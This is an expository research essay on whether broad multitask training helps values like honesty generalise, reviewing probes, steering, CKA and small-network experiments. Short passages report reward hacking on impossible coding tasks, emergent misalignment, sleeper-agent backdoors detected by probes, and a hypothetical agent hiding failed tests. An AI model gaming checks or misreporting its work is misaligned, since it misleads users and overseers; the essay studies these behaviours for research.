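# Does Broad Multitask Training Make Learned Values Generalize More Reliably?

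## What the question asks and how sharing is measured

Multitask training means training one neural network on many kinds of task, while narrow training uses only one. Developers of language models rely on multitask training heavily, partly because they cannot write training examples for every situation a model will meet. They train behaviours such as honesty or refusing dangerous requests on the situations they can think of, and hope that these behaviours hold in the rest. One argument for this hope is that a network that has to handle many tasks may build internal features that serve several of them. A value attached to such a feature would then appear wherever the network uses that feature.

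A company might train a model to be honest in medical conversations, so that it admits when the evidence for a drug is thin and does not invent studies. Later the same model works as a coding agent. It writes a program and runs the tests, two of them fail, and it has to report to a user who plainly hopes for good news. The question is whether it reports the failures, even though none of its honesty training looked like this. A value is a standard that guides a model's choices, and it shows only when standards conflict, as honesty and pleasing the user do here. If every test had passed, a truthful report would tell us very little about whether the honesty training had carried over.

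The medical training helps only if three conditions hold. First, it must have given the network a feature that medical conversations and code reports share, something like whether a statement matches the evidence, and not just habits about drugs. Second, the honest behaviour must depend on that shared feature, or it won't carry over to code reports. Third, the behaviour that carries over must be honesty. If the people grading the medical answers in fact rewarded a cautious tone, the model may carry over that tone and bury two failed tests in a paragraph of caveats. Harmful behaviour can also spread this way, as in emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples produces broadly harmful behaviour.

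The argument is that broad training produces shared features, shared features help values transfer, and this transfer leads to reliable good behaviour. Evidence for one of these steps gives little support to the next.

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, comes closest to a real test of the medical case. The researchers replaced 5 percent of a model's training data in one stage with health conversations that rewarded beneficial behaviour, and compared it with a model trained for the same amount on the standard data alone. One test used impossible coding tasks to check for reward hacking, which means scoring well by gaming the checks instead of doing the work. The score for avoiding it rose from 13.6 to 40.0 percent. This is evidence of a change in behaviour, but it doesn't show whether a feature shared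 by the health and coding tasks caused the change.

### Training stages and kinds of breadth

"Training on many tasks" can mean different things at different stages of training. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. This is by far the broadest stage, and after it the model can continue almost any kind of text but has no settled way of treating a user. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to imitate example responses. In preference training, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and training shifts the model towards the preferred ones. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a grader or an automatic check scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers often combine the last two by training a reward model on the comparisons and using its scores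 for reinforcement learning.

The training stage matters for the first link. A network trained from scratch has to build its features, whereas a model entering reinforcement learning already has many from pretraining, some of them probably shared across subjects. The relevant question in reinforcement learning may therefore be which existing feature the new behaviour comes to depend on.

Training can be broad in four ways, and studies differ in which ones they vary. Breadth of tasks is variety in what the model has to do, such as answering a question, summarising a document or fixing a program. Breadth of domains is variety in subject matter, such as medicine, law and engineering. Breadth of formats is variety in the form of the data, such as a chat, a long session with tools or an essay. Breadth of values is variety in the standards that training rewards.

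Park (2026) varies the tasks in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, training small networks on between one and seven geometric tasks over the same set of city coordinates. Jagadeesh and colleagues vary values and domains. Their full dataset covers fifteen traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, across twelve domains. They also point to a change of format in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026), where documents explaining why a behaviour is right improved alignment on unseen cases more than demonstrations of the behaviour alone did.

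These distinctions affect how to interpret the health-only experiment. It was narrow in domain, but its health conversations rewarded beneficial behaviour in general, whereas the company in the example trained only honesty. The other 95 percent of the data was a standard reinforcement learning mixture. The experiment therefore shows that a narrow addition to broad training can have broad effects. A model trained only on health conversations could behave quite differently.

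### Representations, features and directions

Each layer of a language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, called activations. The pattern of these numbers is the model's representation of the input. One can treat the list as a point in activation space, which has one dimension per number. Similar inputs often lie near each other in this space.

A feature is a property of the input, or of the response the model is about to give, that we can read from the representation, such as the language of the text or whether a claim is false. A direction is a line through activation space along which a feature varies. Moving one way along it might correspond to "more likely false" and the other way to "more likely true". To measure the feature in an activation *h*, we project *h* onto the direction by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the products.

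The idea that features correspond to directions is a hypothesis. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) judge it a useful approximation in some settings. They list counterexamples in which a feature follows a curve or spreads over several interacting parts of the space. They also define "feature" more strictly, requiring that it affect behaviour as well as be readable. The looser definition, which requires only that a feature be readable, is more useful for studying sharing because it separates whether we can read a feature from whether the model uses it. Most of the difficulty arises because a feature can be readable without being used.

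Single neurons are poor evidence of sharing. Barez and colleagues describe how one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, perhaps because networks represent more features than they have neurons. A neuron that fires for both drug doses and failed tests may therefore represent two separate features. A feature is shared only if the same property can be read in the same way in both contexts.

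### Reading a feature and pushing on it

Suppose Network A has two neurons, one that tracks topic strongly and one that tracks truth weakly. Network B has a single neuron, which tracks topic.

| Input | A, neuron 1 | A, neuron 2 | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True medical claim | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| False medical claim | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| True code report | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| False code report | −3 | −1 | −1 |

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of neuron activations. Researchers fit the weights to activations from statements labelled true or false. On Network A, the fitted probe puts all its weight on neuron 2 and gets every case right. On Network B, it does no better than chance because true and false claims produce the same activation. To test for sharing, researchers train the probe on medical claims and test it on code reports. If it still works, the same direction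 separates true from false in both domains.

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) found that representations with similar probe accuracy on familiar data often differ widely on data unlike the training examples. Success on medical claims alone therefore gives little reason to expect success on code, so the second domain is essential.

Even a probe that works in both places shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls this distinction between availability and causal use well established. A probe may succeed because the information is left over from earlier processing, even if no later layer uses it, or because the probe detects something that merely correlates with truth in the examples, such as confident wording. To check whether a probe succeeds only because it is flexible, Barez and colleagues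 recommend training the same probe on randomly assigned labels and measuring how much accuracy remains. This control doesn't reveal whether the probe relies on confident wording. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that a failed probe is also poor evidence that the information is absent, because the network may hold it in a form the probe cannot read.

The other common way to find a direction needs no classifier. One averages the activations over examples with the property, averages them over examples without it, and subtracts:

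direction = average of *h* (with the property) − average of *h* (without it)

In Network A, the two true inputs average (0, 1) and the two false ones average (0, −1), so the difference is (0, 2), which reflects only truth. If the researcher had carelessly compared true medical claims with false code reports, the difference would be (6, 2), and the supposed truth direction would mostly reflect topic. *Genesis Steering* (2026) reviews work showing that this happens in real models, where an extracted direction depends on the contrasting examples and the design of the prompts, and a direction meant to capture refusal can also include style and capabilities.

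Once researchers have a direction, they can steer the model by adding a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model runs, then check whether its behaviour changes. They can also remove the component of the activations that lies along the direction and see what stops working. If nothing does, the network may have a second copy of the information elsewhere.

Pushing a model's activations along a direction sometimes gives a different answer from reading them with a probe. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that pushes along a refusal direction changed whether small language models opened their answers with a refusal. Pushes along a direction for answer correctness gave no comparable control. Their effects depended on the size of the push and were about the same whether it went forward or backward, as one would expect from random perturbations.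 The study also found that a probe refitted at a slightly different point in the computation classified just as accurately but had half the causal effect.

Success at reading a feature from a model's activations can be weak evidence that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. The team built a direction from a model's activations as it answered yes or no to generic questions, such as whether it was doing something dangerous, with no example of the trigger or the bad behaviour. On a scale where 50 percent is chance, the direction scored over 99 percent at telling triggered from untriggered prompts. MacDiarmid and colleagues argued that the two groups of activations lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them. The result is useful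 for building an alarm, but it is weak evidence that the model has a general feature for danger and acts on it.

Barez and colleagues warn that a steering direction found on one dataset may fail on another, and that steering may work by disturbing several features at once. Suppose a direction predicts whether statements are true in both medicine and code, and steering along it changes how honestly the model reports in both. Together, these results would be much better evidence than either alone, but they would not fully explain what determines the model's reports.

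### Comparing whole representations

Probes and directions look for one named feature at a time, and as Park remarks, "linear probing only surfaces what we look for". Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares two representations wholesale. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for this purpose. Feed the same *n* inputs to two networks and write the activations as matrices X and Y, with one row per input and one column per neuron. Centre each column by subtracting its average. Then linear CKA is

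CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The top measures how strongly the neurons of one network vary with those of the other, and the bottom rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1. The score asks, in effect, whether the two networks agree about which inputs resemble each other. It does not change if one rotates a representation or multiplies all of it by a constant, which is sensible, since two networks have no reason to store the same information in the same neurons.

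The columns of the toy table already average zero, so they need no centering. YᵀX is (12, 0), so the numerator of CKA is 12² = 144. XᵀX has 36 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which gives a norm of √(36² + 4²) ≈ 36.2, and YᵀY is 4. CKA is therefore 144 / (36.2 × 4) ≈ 0.99. By this measure the networks are nearly identical, although Network B contains no information about truth. If B's one neuron tracked truth instead of topic, the score would drop to 0.11.

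This happens because CKA weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, as *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) explains. A low-variance feature can therefore strongly affect behaviour while contributing almost nothing to the score. In one experiment reviewed in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), researchers removed components from a representation, and CKA still indicated high similarity after the model's accuracy had fallen by more than 15 percent.

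Too few inputs also inflate the score. If two networks' activations are random noise, with *d* neurons each and *n* inputs, their expected CKA is roughly *d*/(*n* + *d*). With eight times as many neurons as inputs, unrelated representations would therefore score about 0.89. Picking the best match among many pairs of layers raises the score further. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for both effects by shuffling one network's inputs many times and counting only similarity above the level the shuffled versions reach. They applied this correction to earlier findings that vision and language models grow more alike as they become more capable. The correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a measure of whether each input has the same nearest neighbours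 in both networks, so some of the convergence was real.

CKA can also come out too low. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that moving a single input's activation far enough can sharply lower the score, even when everything else stays the same. They also altered networks to raise or lower their CKA at will with little change in the networks' behaviour. A high score from a study with plenty of inputs and a proper baseline is decent evidence that two networks organise their inputs alike, but it doesn't show whether honesty is part of what they share.

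### Transfer and reliability

Transfer means that training in one setting changes behaviour in another. For transfer to be reliable, the behaviour must also change in the intended way, consistently across the situations that matter. A model that becomes more honest about code in most conversations but less honest when the user is in a hurry shows plenty of transfer, but its reports can't be relied on.

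The health-only experiment shows that a model can improve on average and still be unreliable. Of the 19 evaluations that Jagadeesh and colleagues report for that model, 17 improved, 14 of them by a statistically significant margin, and the average gain was 11.3 percentage points. That is a strong result for transfer. However, one evaluation got significantly worse, and the model's score of 40 percent on the impossible coding tasks, though about three times the baseline, still leaves a lot of reward hacking. The user waiting to hear about two failed tests needs that particular report to be true, which an average over benchmarks cannot guarantee.

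Shared features also change the pattern of failure. If a single feature governs honesty about both drugs and code, a bad batch of training data or an odd prompt that disturbs the feature can affect both domains at once, whereas a fault in one of two separate habits would leave the other intact. Sharing makes behaviour in different domains improve and worsen together, so tests that look only for improvement will miss the joint failures.

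## Why learning many tasks can force a shared representation

The usual argument that broad training produces shared features is that each task rules out some of the ways a network could represent its inputs, so the more tasks a network has to do, the fewer representations will work for all of them. If the only task is to tell medical claims from code reports, either Network A or Network B will work. If the network must also tell true statements from false ones, Network B no longer works, because its one neuron responds identically to true and false statements.

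Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that fewer representations can handle N tasks than can handle a smaller number M, so the range of possible solutions should shrink as developers train more general models. They call this the multitask scaling hypothesis and trace it to Cao and Yamins's "contravariance principle," which holds that an easy goal has many solutions and a hard goal has fewer. They also count next-word prediction as many tasks in one, which would subject every large language model to this constraint from the start.

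Part of the hypothesis follows from logic alone. Any representation that suffices for ten tasks also suffices for the first nine, so adding the tenth can't enlarge the set of representations that suffice. Whether it shrinks the set depends on the task. A task that only rewords an earlier one rules out no representations, so the number of tasks can overstate the breadth of training.

Even if few solutions fit many tasks, those solutions need not share features across tasks. A large network could detect unsupported claims about drugs with one set of neurons and unsupported claims about code with another, satisfying both constraints without sharing anything. Huh and colleagues mainly study whether separately trained networks come to represent data alike, which two networks could do even if each used different features for different tasks. They explain this convergence partly by a simplicity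 bias, the tendency of deep networks to settle on simple solutions that fit the data, which they expect to be stronger in bigger models. One feature used twice is often simpler than two features, so this bias would also favour sharing within a network. The argument for shared features depends heavily on this bias, because bigger models also have more room for separate solutions.

Their evidence is suggestive. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more of a standard set of visual tasks had more similar representations, but the models also differed in architecture, data and training objective, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of training tasks. Similarity between language and vision models grew, but only to 0.16 on a scale with a maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or real difference, and *Representation Alignment Rests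 on Linear Structure* (2026) finds no consensus yet on what the representations are converging towards. Better tests vary the number of tasks directly in small networks, as *Multi-Task Pretraining Drives Representational Convergence* does.

### How training arrives at a shared solution

*Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997) explained how ordinary training could produce shared features even in a network with room to keep its tasks separate. Caruana's networks had one hidden layer between the inputs and the outputs, with one output per task. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error at each output, and the adjustments from all the tasks add up at the hidden layer. If two tasks benefit from the same feature, both push the weights towards it.

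In one experiment, Caruana trained a network to choose a steering direction from a single line of a simulated road image and, at the same time, to do eight related tasks on the same images, such as locating the edges of the road. Its steering error was 16 percent lower than that of the best network trained on steering alone. Caruana then shuffled the answers to the extra tasks among the training images, so that the network still had nine outputs but eight of them were unrelated to the image. The advantage disappeared, so it had come from the content of the extra tasks.

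If two related tasks depend on the same feature and their labels contain independent errors, training on both averages out some of the errors. A feature that is hard to learn from one task may also be easy to learn from another. Both benefits fade once each task has plenty of data. But Caruana's earlier paper, *Learning Many Related Tasks at the Same Time With Backpropagation*, describes an effect called representation bias that can persist even with unlimited data.

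Suppose a network can solve task 1 with representation A or B, and task 2 with representation A or C. Caruana constructed tasks like this, and networks trained on either task alone were equally likely to learn each of its two solutions. Networks trained on both usually learned A, which serves both. In another version, task 1 strongly favored B. Networks trained on both tasks then usually solved task 2 with C, rather than splitting evenly between A and C, because task 1 had pulled the hidden layer towards B and away from A. A strong bias in one task can therefore drive another away from a solution they could have shared.

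These networks had enough neurons to solve the tasks separately, so they didn't have to share. The tasks shared neurons at first because the weights started out random, and they would separate only if training pushed them apart. Caruana also pointed out that the experiments show that training tends towards the common solution, but not that this solution is the right one.

Tasks with little in common tend to use different hidden neurons. Caruana trained one network on 120 small functions, each using three of six variables, and measured how much each output depended on each of the 64 hidden neurons. The more related two functions were, the more neurons their outputs shared, and outputs for functions with no variables in common tended to use different neurons. The network received no labels showing which functions were related. By the same reasoning, honesty about medicine and honesty about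 code should come to share a feature if that feature reduces the error on both.

### How several answers fix a hidden state

*Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) proves a stronger result than the tendency Caruana describes, but for a narrower case. If a network answers enough questions about a hidden state, and its confidence in each answer is accurate, its activations must contain the state's coordinates.

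The hidden state is a point in a space of D dimensions. For a piece of fruit, the coordinates might be ripeness and calorie content. The network receives only *t* noisy measurements of the point, scrambled by an unknown function that never gives two different points the same result. Each task is a yes-or-no question about whether the point lies on a particular side of a straight boundary. The network outputs a probability of "yes" for each question, and the theorem assumes these probabilities are exactly right given the measurements.

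The proof works backwards from confidence to distance. Averaging the measurements gives a best estimate of the point, with an error of σ/√*t* in each direction, where σ is the noise in one measurement. If the estimate lies far inside the "yes" side of a boundary, the correct probability is close to 100 percent. If it lies exactly on the boundary, the correct probability is 50 percent. In general,

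probability of yes = Φ(*k*√*t* / σ)

where *k* is the distance from the estimate to the boundary, counted as positive on the "yes" side, and Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations. Since Φ always rises, one can invert it:

*k* = (σ/√*t*) · Φ⁻¹(probability of yes)

Each accurate probability therefore determines the point's distance to one boundary. Vafidis and colleagues recover the point from these distances by trilateration, which a phone can also use to work out its position from its distances to several cell towers.

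Suppose, in two dimensions, that the boundaries are the lines x = 0 and x + y = 1, and that σ/√*t* is 2. Suppose also that the network answers "yes" with probability 84.1 percent to the first question and 85.6 percent to the second. Since Φ(1) is 0.841, the distance to x = 0 is 2 × 1 = 2. Since Φ(1.061) is 0.856, the distance to x + y = 1 is 2 × 1.061 ≈ 2.12, or 3/√2.

The first distance alone leaves a line of possible points, since (2, 0), (2, 2) and (2, 50) are all 2 away from x = 0. The distance to the other boundary is (x + y − 1)/√2. If that distance is 3/√2, then x + y = 4, and since x = 2, the point must be (2, 2).

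This point can also be used to answer questions that were not among the training tasks. For example, if the question is whether x is greater than y, the right answer is 50 percent, because the estimate lies exactly on the line x = y. The theorem is relevant to transfer because a new task about the same hidden state needs only a new way of reading coordinates that the network already has.

The example also shows why the theorem needs its conditions:

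- **Noise.** Without any noise, both answers would be 100 percent "yes", and every point on the "yes" side of both lines would fit.
- **Enough different tasks.** There must be at least as many tasks as hidden dimensions, and their boundaries must face in enough different directions to span the space. The boundaries x = 0 and x = 1 are parallel, so even perfect answers to both would leave y undetermined.
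- **Straight boundaries.** The boundaries must be straight in the space of the hidden state, although they can look very crooked in the scrambled input. Vafidis and colleagues extend the argument to gently curved boundaries.

The network computes its answers from its activations, so anything that can be worked out from the answers can also be worked out from the activations. With the usual S-shaped output function, a linear probe can recover the coordinates almost exactly. If the tasks greatly outnumber the dimensions and their boundaries lie at random angles, the coordinates also vary along perpendicular directions, which makes it easier to read one without interference from another. Real networks don't give perfect probabilities, but if their errors are independent and average zero, the error in the recovered point is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks.

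Vafidis and colleagues checked the theory on small trained networks. They fitted a linear probe on three quarters of a two-dimensional space and tested it on the remaining quarter, where it typically explained 96 percent of the variation in the coordinates. A probe fitted on all four quarters explained 97 percent. Results were poor when there were fewer tasks than dimensions, and a network trained without noise did not form the two-dimensional map.

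### What this implies for values

This argument fits honesty fairly well, because whether a statement matches the evidence is a fact about the situation, and questions in medicine, law and programming all depend on it. Other values may have no hidden state in common. The theorem assumes that all the tasks depend on one point, which breaks down into separate coordinates, and Vafidis and colleagues acknowledge that not every problem breaks down this way. Refusing to help with a weapon and admitting to failed tests might both depend on some general quantity, such as harm to other people. If they depend on unrelated quantities, broad training could produce a separate feature for each, and training on one behavior would do little for the other.

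The multitask scaling hypothesis has a similar limit. Huh and colleagues expect convergence because many tasks draw on the same underlying reality, but they concede that the argument needs more care for abstract concepts. People share a physical world but disagree about standards, so a model trained on many people's judgements may have to represent who holds which standard. The hypothesis gives no reason to expect the model to follow any particular one of them.

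Even for honesty, broad training could fail if every domain weighs honesty and pleasing the user in the same way. Let x be how well an answer matches the evidence and y how much it pleases the user. Suppose that graders in every domain approve an answer when x + y is high enough, so that a pleasant half-truth can do as well as an unwelcome truth. The boundaries between approved and rejected answers are then parallel. The developer could add law, engineering and tax advice, each with its own threshold, and the graders' decisions would still give information only about the sum. Adding domains helps separate honesty from pleasing only if some of their tasks weigh the two differently, such as one where the grader approves a plain report of two failed tests to a user who hoped for good news.

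In another, more encouraging experiment, Vafidis and colleagues trained networks on points whose two coordinates were strongly correlated, while keeping 24 tasks with boundaries at different angles. The probe still worked well in unfamiliar parts of the space at a correlation of 0.97, and its performance dropped sharply only when the correlation was perfect. If honest medical answers in the training data nearly always sound cautious, a modest number of blunt true answers and cautious false ones might be enough for a model to represent honesty separately from tone, though this is a guess based on a very simple network.

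Language models also may not meet the theorem's conditions. The proof requires one internal state that yields the answers to all the tasks, whereas a language model usually does one task per prompt. Vafidis and colleagues tested a network on two tasks, deciding which of two inputs was larger and deciding whether their sum was positive, and used a signal to select the one task it should answer. The network developed separate mechanisms in separate regions of activation space, and the two inputs could no longer be read from its activity. Vafidis and colleagues still think next-word prediction fits their framework, because a good language model is roughly an optimal classifier over possible next words and the meaning of the text acts as the hidden state. So far this is an analogy that they have not proved for language models.

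Even if the analogy holds, the theorem covers only what the activations contain. To predict both honest writing and skilful lies, a model needs to track which statements match the evidence, and that information is as useful for deceiving a user as for informing one.

### The cost of sharing

Shared features make related tasks faster to learn, but they cause interference when a network performs several tasks at the same time, according to *Multitasking Capability Versus Learning Efficiency in Neural Network Architectures* by Musslick, Saxe and colleagues. Psychologists and neuroscientists have studied this interference as a possible reason why people can talk while walking but can't do two sums in their heads at once.

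In this literature, "multitasking" means performing several tasks simultaneously, in a single pass through the network. A network trained on many tasks may well still perform them one at a time. Ravi, Musslick and colleagues (2020) warn in *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* that people easily confuse multitask training with multitasking, and the two can have opposite effects on the sharing of representations.

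Ravi and colleagues use a simulated drone that receives a GPS position and a camera image. It can use either input to report a location in the image or a type of object, which makes four tasks. If the network uses the same encoding of the GPS position for both GPS tasks, learning one helps it learn the other. But suppose the drone has to locate a GPS position and name the object in the camera image at the same time. Both inputs and both outputs are active, so the GPS encoding also feeds into the object output and corrupts the answer. A separate encoding for each task avoids this interference but takes longer to learn.

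Training the drone to perform one task at a time generally leads to shared features, because the tasks don't interfere with each other. When it must perform tasks simultaneously, shared features let one task disrupt another, and the resulting errors push the network towards separate features. A study showing that "multitask training" separates features may therefore be about simultaneous performance. If so, it would be poor evidence against sharing in a language model that learns many tasks but performs them one at a time.

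These results differ from those of Vafidis and colleagues, whose networks formed a shared map when they answered all the questions at once and separate mechanisms when they answered one at a time. The inputs probably explain most of the difference. All the questions in their main experiments concerned the same point, so the network could use one map to answer them all. The drone's simultaneous tasks start from different inputs, and sharing lets one signal leak into the other. When the drone does one task at a time, two tasks can reuse the same encoding of the same input, whereas the network with the task signal needed a difference for one task and a sum for the other. Simultaneous training seems to matter less than whether the tasks can use the same information without interfering with each other.

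Sagiv, Musslick and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiency of learning vs. processing*, work out when sharing is worth its cost. In their model, an agent earns one unit of reward for each task it gets right. With shared features it has to do the tasks in sequence, and it loses C units on the second task, 2C on the third and so on. With separate features it can do them all at once, but it learns more slowly. If there are always two tasks, a fully trained agent earns 2 − C per round with shared features and 2 with separate ones. Counting the successes on each task over the whole period, with any discount for later rewards, sharing pays when

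successes with shared features / successes with separate features > 2 / (2 − C)

If faster learning brings 25 percent more successes, sharing is better when C is below 0.4. Across a wide range of settings, the agent chose faster learning over better long-run performance.

A bigger network might not escape the trade-off. *Topological limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures* explains how even modest sharing of representations can severely limit the number of tasks a network can perform at once without interference. Sagiv and colleagues describe this limit as relatively insensitive to network size.

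It is unclear how much of this applies to values. A coding agent reporting two failed tests has to be both honest and considerate, but these standards apply to one input and one response, whereas the drone's tasks are independent. The closer parallel is an agent that has to report the test results while handling an unrelated request in the same conversation. Tests that give the model one task at a time could miss interference between the two tasks.

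## What small trained networks show about breadth and sharing

It would be very expensive to retrain a large language model several times to see how each added kind of task changes its features. Small networks make the experiment affordable, and with artificial data the researcher also knows which hidden state the tasks share. Park used such networks to test Huh and colleagues' claim that more varied tasks push networks towards the same representation.

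### Seven tasks about one map

Park gave a random identification number to each of 5,075 real cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. The network learns to predict, character by character, lines of text that answer seven kinds of question about these cities. For example, "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769" gives the distance between two of them. Because the identification numbers are random and the training text leaves out the coordinates, the network can infer where a city is only from these answers.

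| Task | What the network has to answer | How it arranges the cities if it learns only this task |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | How far apart two cities are | Thread-like strands |
| Angle | The angle that three cities form | A two-dimensional sheet |
| Triangle area | The area between three cities | Arcs |
| Perimeter | The length of the outline through several cities | A sheet, in many runs |
| Compass | Which of eight directions leads from one city to another | Separate clusters |
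| Inside | Whether a city lies within the outline around some others | A diffuse cloud |
| Crossing | Whether the line between two cities crosses the line between two others | Nothing, because it fails to learn the task |

The networks were six-layer transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. Each trained on 42 million lines regardless of its number of tasks, so the multitask networks did not train for longer.

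Networks trained on a single task learned six of the seven tasks, and a linear probe could eventually recover the coordinates almost perfectly from each of the six. Yet representational similarity (CKA) between networks trained on different tasks fell as low as 0.48, with the distance task the clear outlier. Both results can hold because training rewards only correct answers. Networks can therefore differ in how strongly the coordinates show up in their activations and in what else they store, and neither difference affects a linear probe much. For instance, the compass task has only eight possible answers, and its clusters correspond to those directions. Nobody has explained why the distance task produces strands, and Park found the result surprising. Networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights could also differ considerably.

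### What a second task changes

With two tasks per network, the differences shrank. Every pair of networks trained on different combinations scored above 0.84 in the fifth layer, even when they had no task in common (for example, distance and triangle area versus inside and perimeter). Averaged over pairs with no task in common, CKA was about 0.85 in layers four to six with either two or three tasks, but in layer three it was still rising from two tasks to three. Too few inputs can inflate CKA, but Park compared roughly 4,500 cities, with 256 numbers for each, and unrelated representations of that size would score only about 0.05.

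The probes already suggest that the network builds a map without the second task. As *Multi-Task Pretraining Drives Representational Convergence* explains in its account of the same experiments, all the trained networks contain a linear map of the world, and multitask training makes it larger until it dominates the activations. In a network trained on all seven tasks, a plot of the directions of greatest variation looks like a map of the world, so no probe is needed to find it.

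CKA can rise sharply when two networks amplify a feature they already share. Suppose each network has one neuron that tracks the shared feature and another that tracks something the other network doesn't represent. If all the neurons vary by the same amount, CKA is 0.5. Now double the activations of the shared feature in both networks. CKA becomes 2⁴/(2⁴ + 1) ≈ 0.94, although neither network has gained or lost any information. Some of the rise from 0.48 to 0.85 is probably a similar change of emphasis, which is still an effect of breadth but a more modest one than creating shared features.

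Park concludes that the variety of tasks drives the convergence, not just the quantity of data. The networks trained on the same total number of lines, which supports this. However, Park generated a million distinct lines per task, so a two-task network saw two million distinct lines, while a single-task network saw one million, each twice as often. Training a single-task network on two million distinct lines would control for this difference.

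Extracting a city's representation requires giving the network a task name followed by the city's number. In the multitask networks, the choice of task made almost no difference to the representation. This more directly suggests that a single network uses the same feature for several tasks, since it seems to look up the same location whether it is about to compute an angle or a perimeter.

The crossing task gives the clearest sign that this sharing is useful. A network trained on crossing alone stayed near chance, and the coordinates never appeared in its activations. Crossing became learnable when it was paired with any of the other six tasks. Park guesses that the partner task supplies the coordinates. That is plausible, since a yes-or-no answer about four cities provides very little information about any of them until the network represents roughly where they are. Caruana had described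 the general case, in which a feature is hard to learn from one task and easy to learn from another.

### Earlier evidence from images

Maziarka, Nowak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relationship Between Disentanglement and Multi-Task Learning*, found a larger gap between narrow and broad training. They used three sets of images generated from known factors, such as the position and size of a shape. For each set they invented ten tasks, and each task was to predict a number that a random function computed from the factors. One network learned all ten tasks, with shared early layers and a separate output section for each task. Ten other networks learned one task each.

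A representation is disentangled if its different coordinates track different factors. One way the study measures this is to hold one factor fixed, vary the others, and guess the fixed factor from the coordinate that varied least. On the three sets of images, these guesses were right 50, 59 and 36 percent of the time for the multitask network, compared with averages of 31, 27 and 21 percent for the single-task networks. Disentanglement was still low in absolute terms. On another measure, which runs from 0 to 1, multitask training raised the score for one image set from 0.01 to 0.15, while a method designed to separate factors reached 0.34.

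Maziarka and colleagues also froze the trained layers and trained a second network to redraw each image from the representation. On the simplest shapes, the error was 36 for the multitask representation, 326 for a single-task one and 308 for one from an untrained network. The single-task representation did worse than the untrained one on all three sets, so narrow training had removed information about the image that random weights preserved.

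Park's single-task networks kept the whole map, probably because each task was broader than it sounds. In the distance task, the network must predict how far a city is from thousands of other cities, and distances to a few known points already fix a location, much as in the theorem on hidden coordinates. Each image task requires one number per image. If this explanation is right, the number of different questions about the same hidden state matters more than the number of tasks a developer could list. Training a model to check medical claims against trials, patient records and its own calculations might then do more to develop a feature like "matches the evidence" than training it to check claims in the same way across ten subjects.

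The image study has two weaknesses as evidence for sharing. First, its design forces every task through the same early layers. When Maziarka and colleagues changed the design to use one common output section, the representation was less disentangled, though still more disentangled than after single-task training. Second, they could not show that disentanglement helps. When they trained the ten tasks on frozen representations from other methods, those from an ordinary compression network gave lower errors on all three sets than those from the method designed to separate factors.

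### Teaching a trained network about new cities

The second half of Park's experiment tests what happens to a shared map when training continues. Park placed 100 invented cities, called Atlantis, in the middle of the Atlantic and fine-tuned the seven-task network on 100,000 lines that mentioned them, all from one task. The training data also included some older lines, to prevent forgetting, and a few examples of every task, none involving Atlantis. If the network uses one map for all seven tasks, learning where a new city is from one task should enable it to answer all seven kinds of question about that city.

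Park scored the result on a scale where 0 means no improvement on the new cities and 1 means that the network handles them as well as ordinary ones. For tasks with numerical answers the scale is logarithmic:

score = log(error before / error after) / log(error before / error on ordinary cities)

If the error on Atlantis starts at 1,000 and falls to 100, and the error on ordinary cities is 10, the score is log 10 / log 100, or 0.5.

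Fine-tuning on angle substantially raised the scores on all six other tasks. This is better evidence of sharing than any similarity score, because it shows that training on one task changed what the network could do on the others. After fine-tuning on distance, the network could give distances to the new cities but could do none of the other tasks with them. Even perimeters did not improve, although a perimeter is just a sum of distances. How related two tasks seem to a person is evidently a poor guide to whether training on one will improve the other.

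The CKA between networks trained on single tasks did help to predict transfer. If the networks for two tasks represented the cities similarly, fine-tuning the seven-task network on one of those tasks tended to help the other. This is puzzling, as Park notes, because the single-task networks are separate models. The seven-task network learned all its tasks together and seemed to have a single map, so the geometry that each task produces alone should no longer matter. Park describes CKA as only a partial or weak predictor.

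Distance also did damage in company. Park fine-tuned on all 21 pairs of tasks, with the simple expectation that a pair should do as well on each test as the better of its two members:

expected score = max(score after task 1 alone, score after task 2 alone)

If training on angle alone raises the score on compass questions about Atlantis to 0.8, adding distance data should leave it at 0.8. But pairs that included distance tended to score lower than expected, and every pair that fell clearly short across the tests included distance. Park calls a task "divergent" if the representation learned from that task alone has low CKA with those learned from the other tasks, and concludes that divergent tasks actively block the integration of new knowledge.

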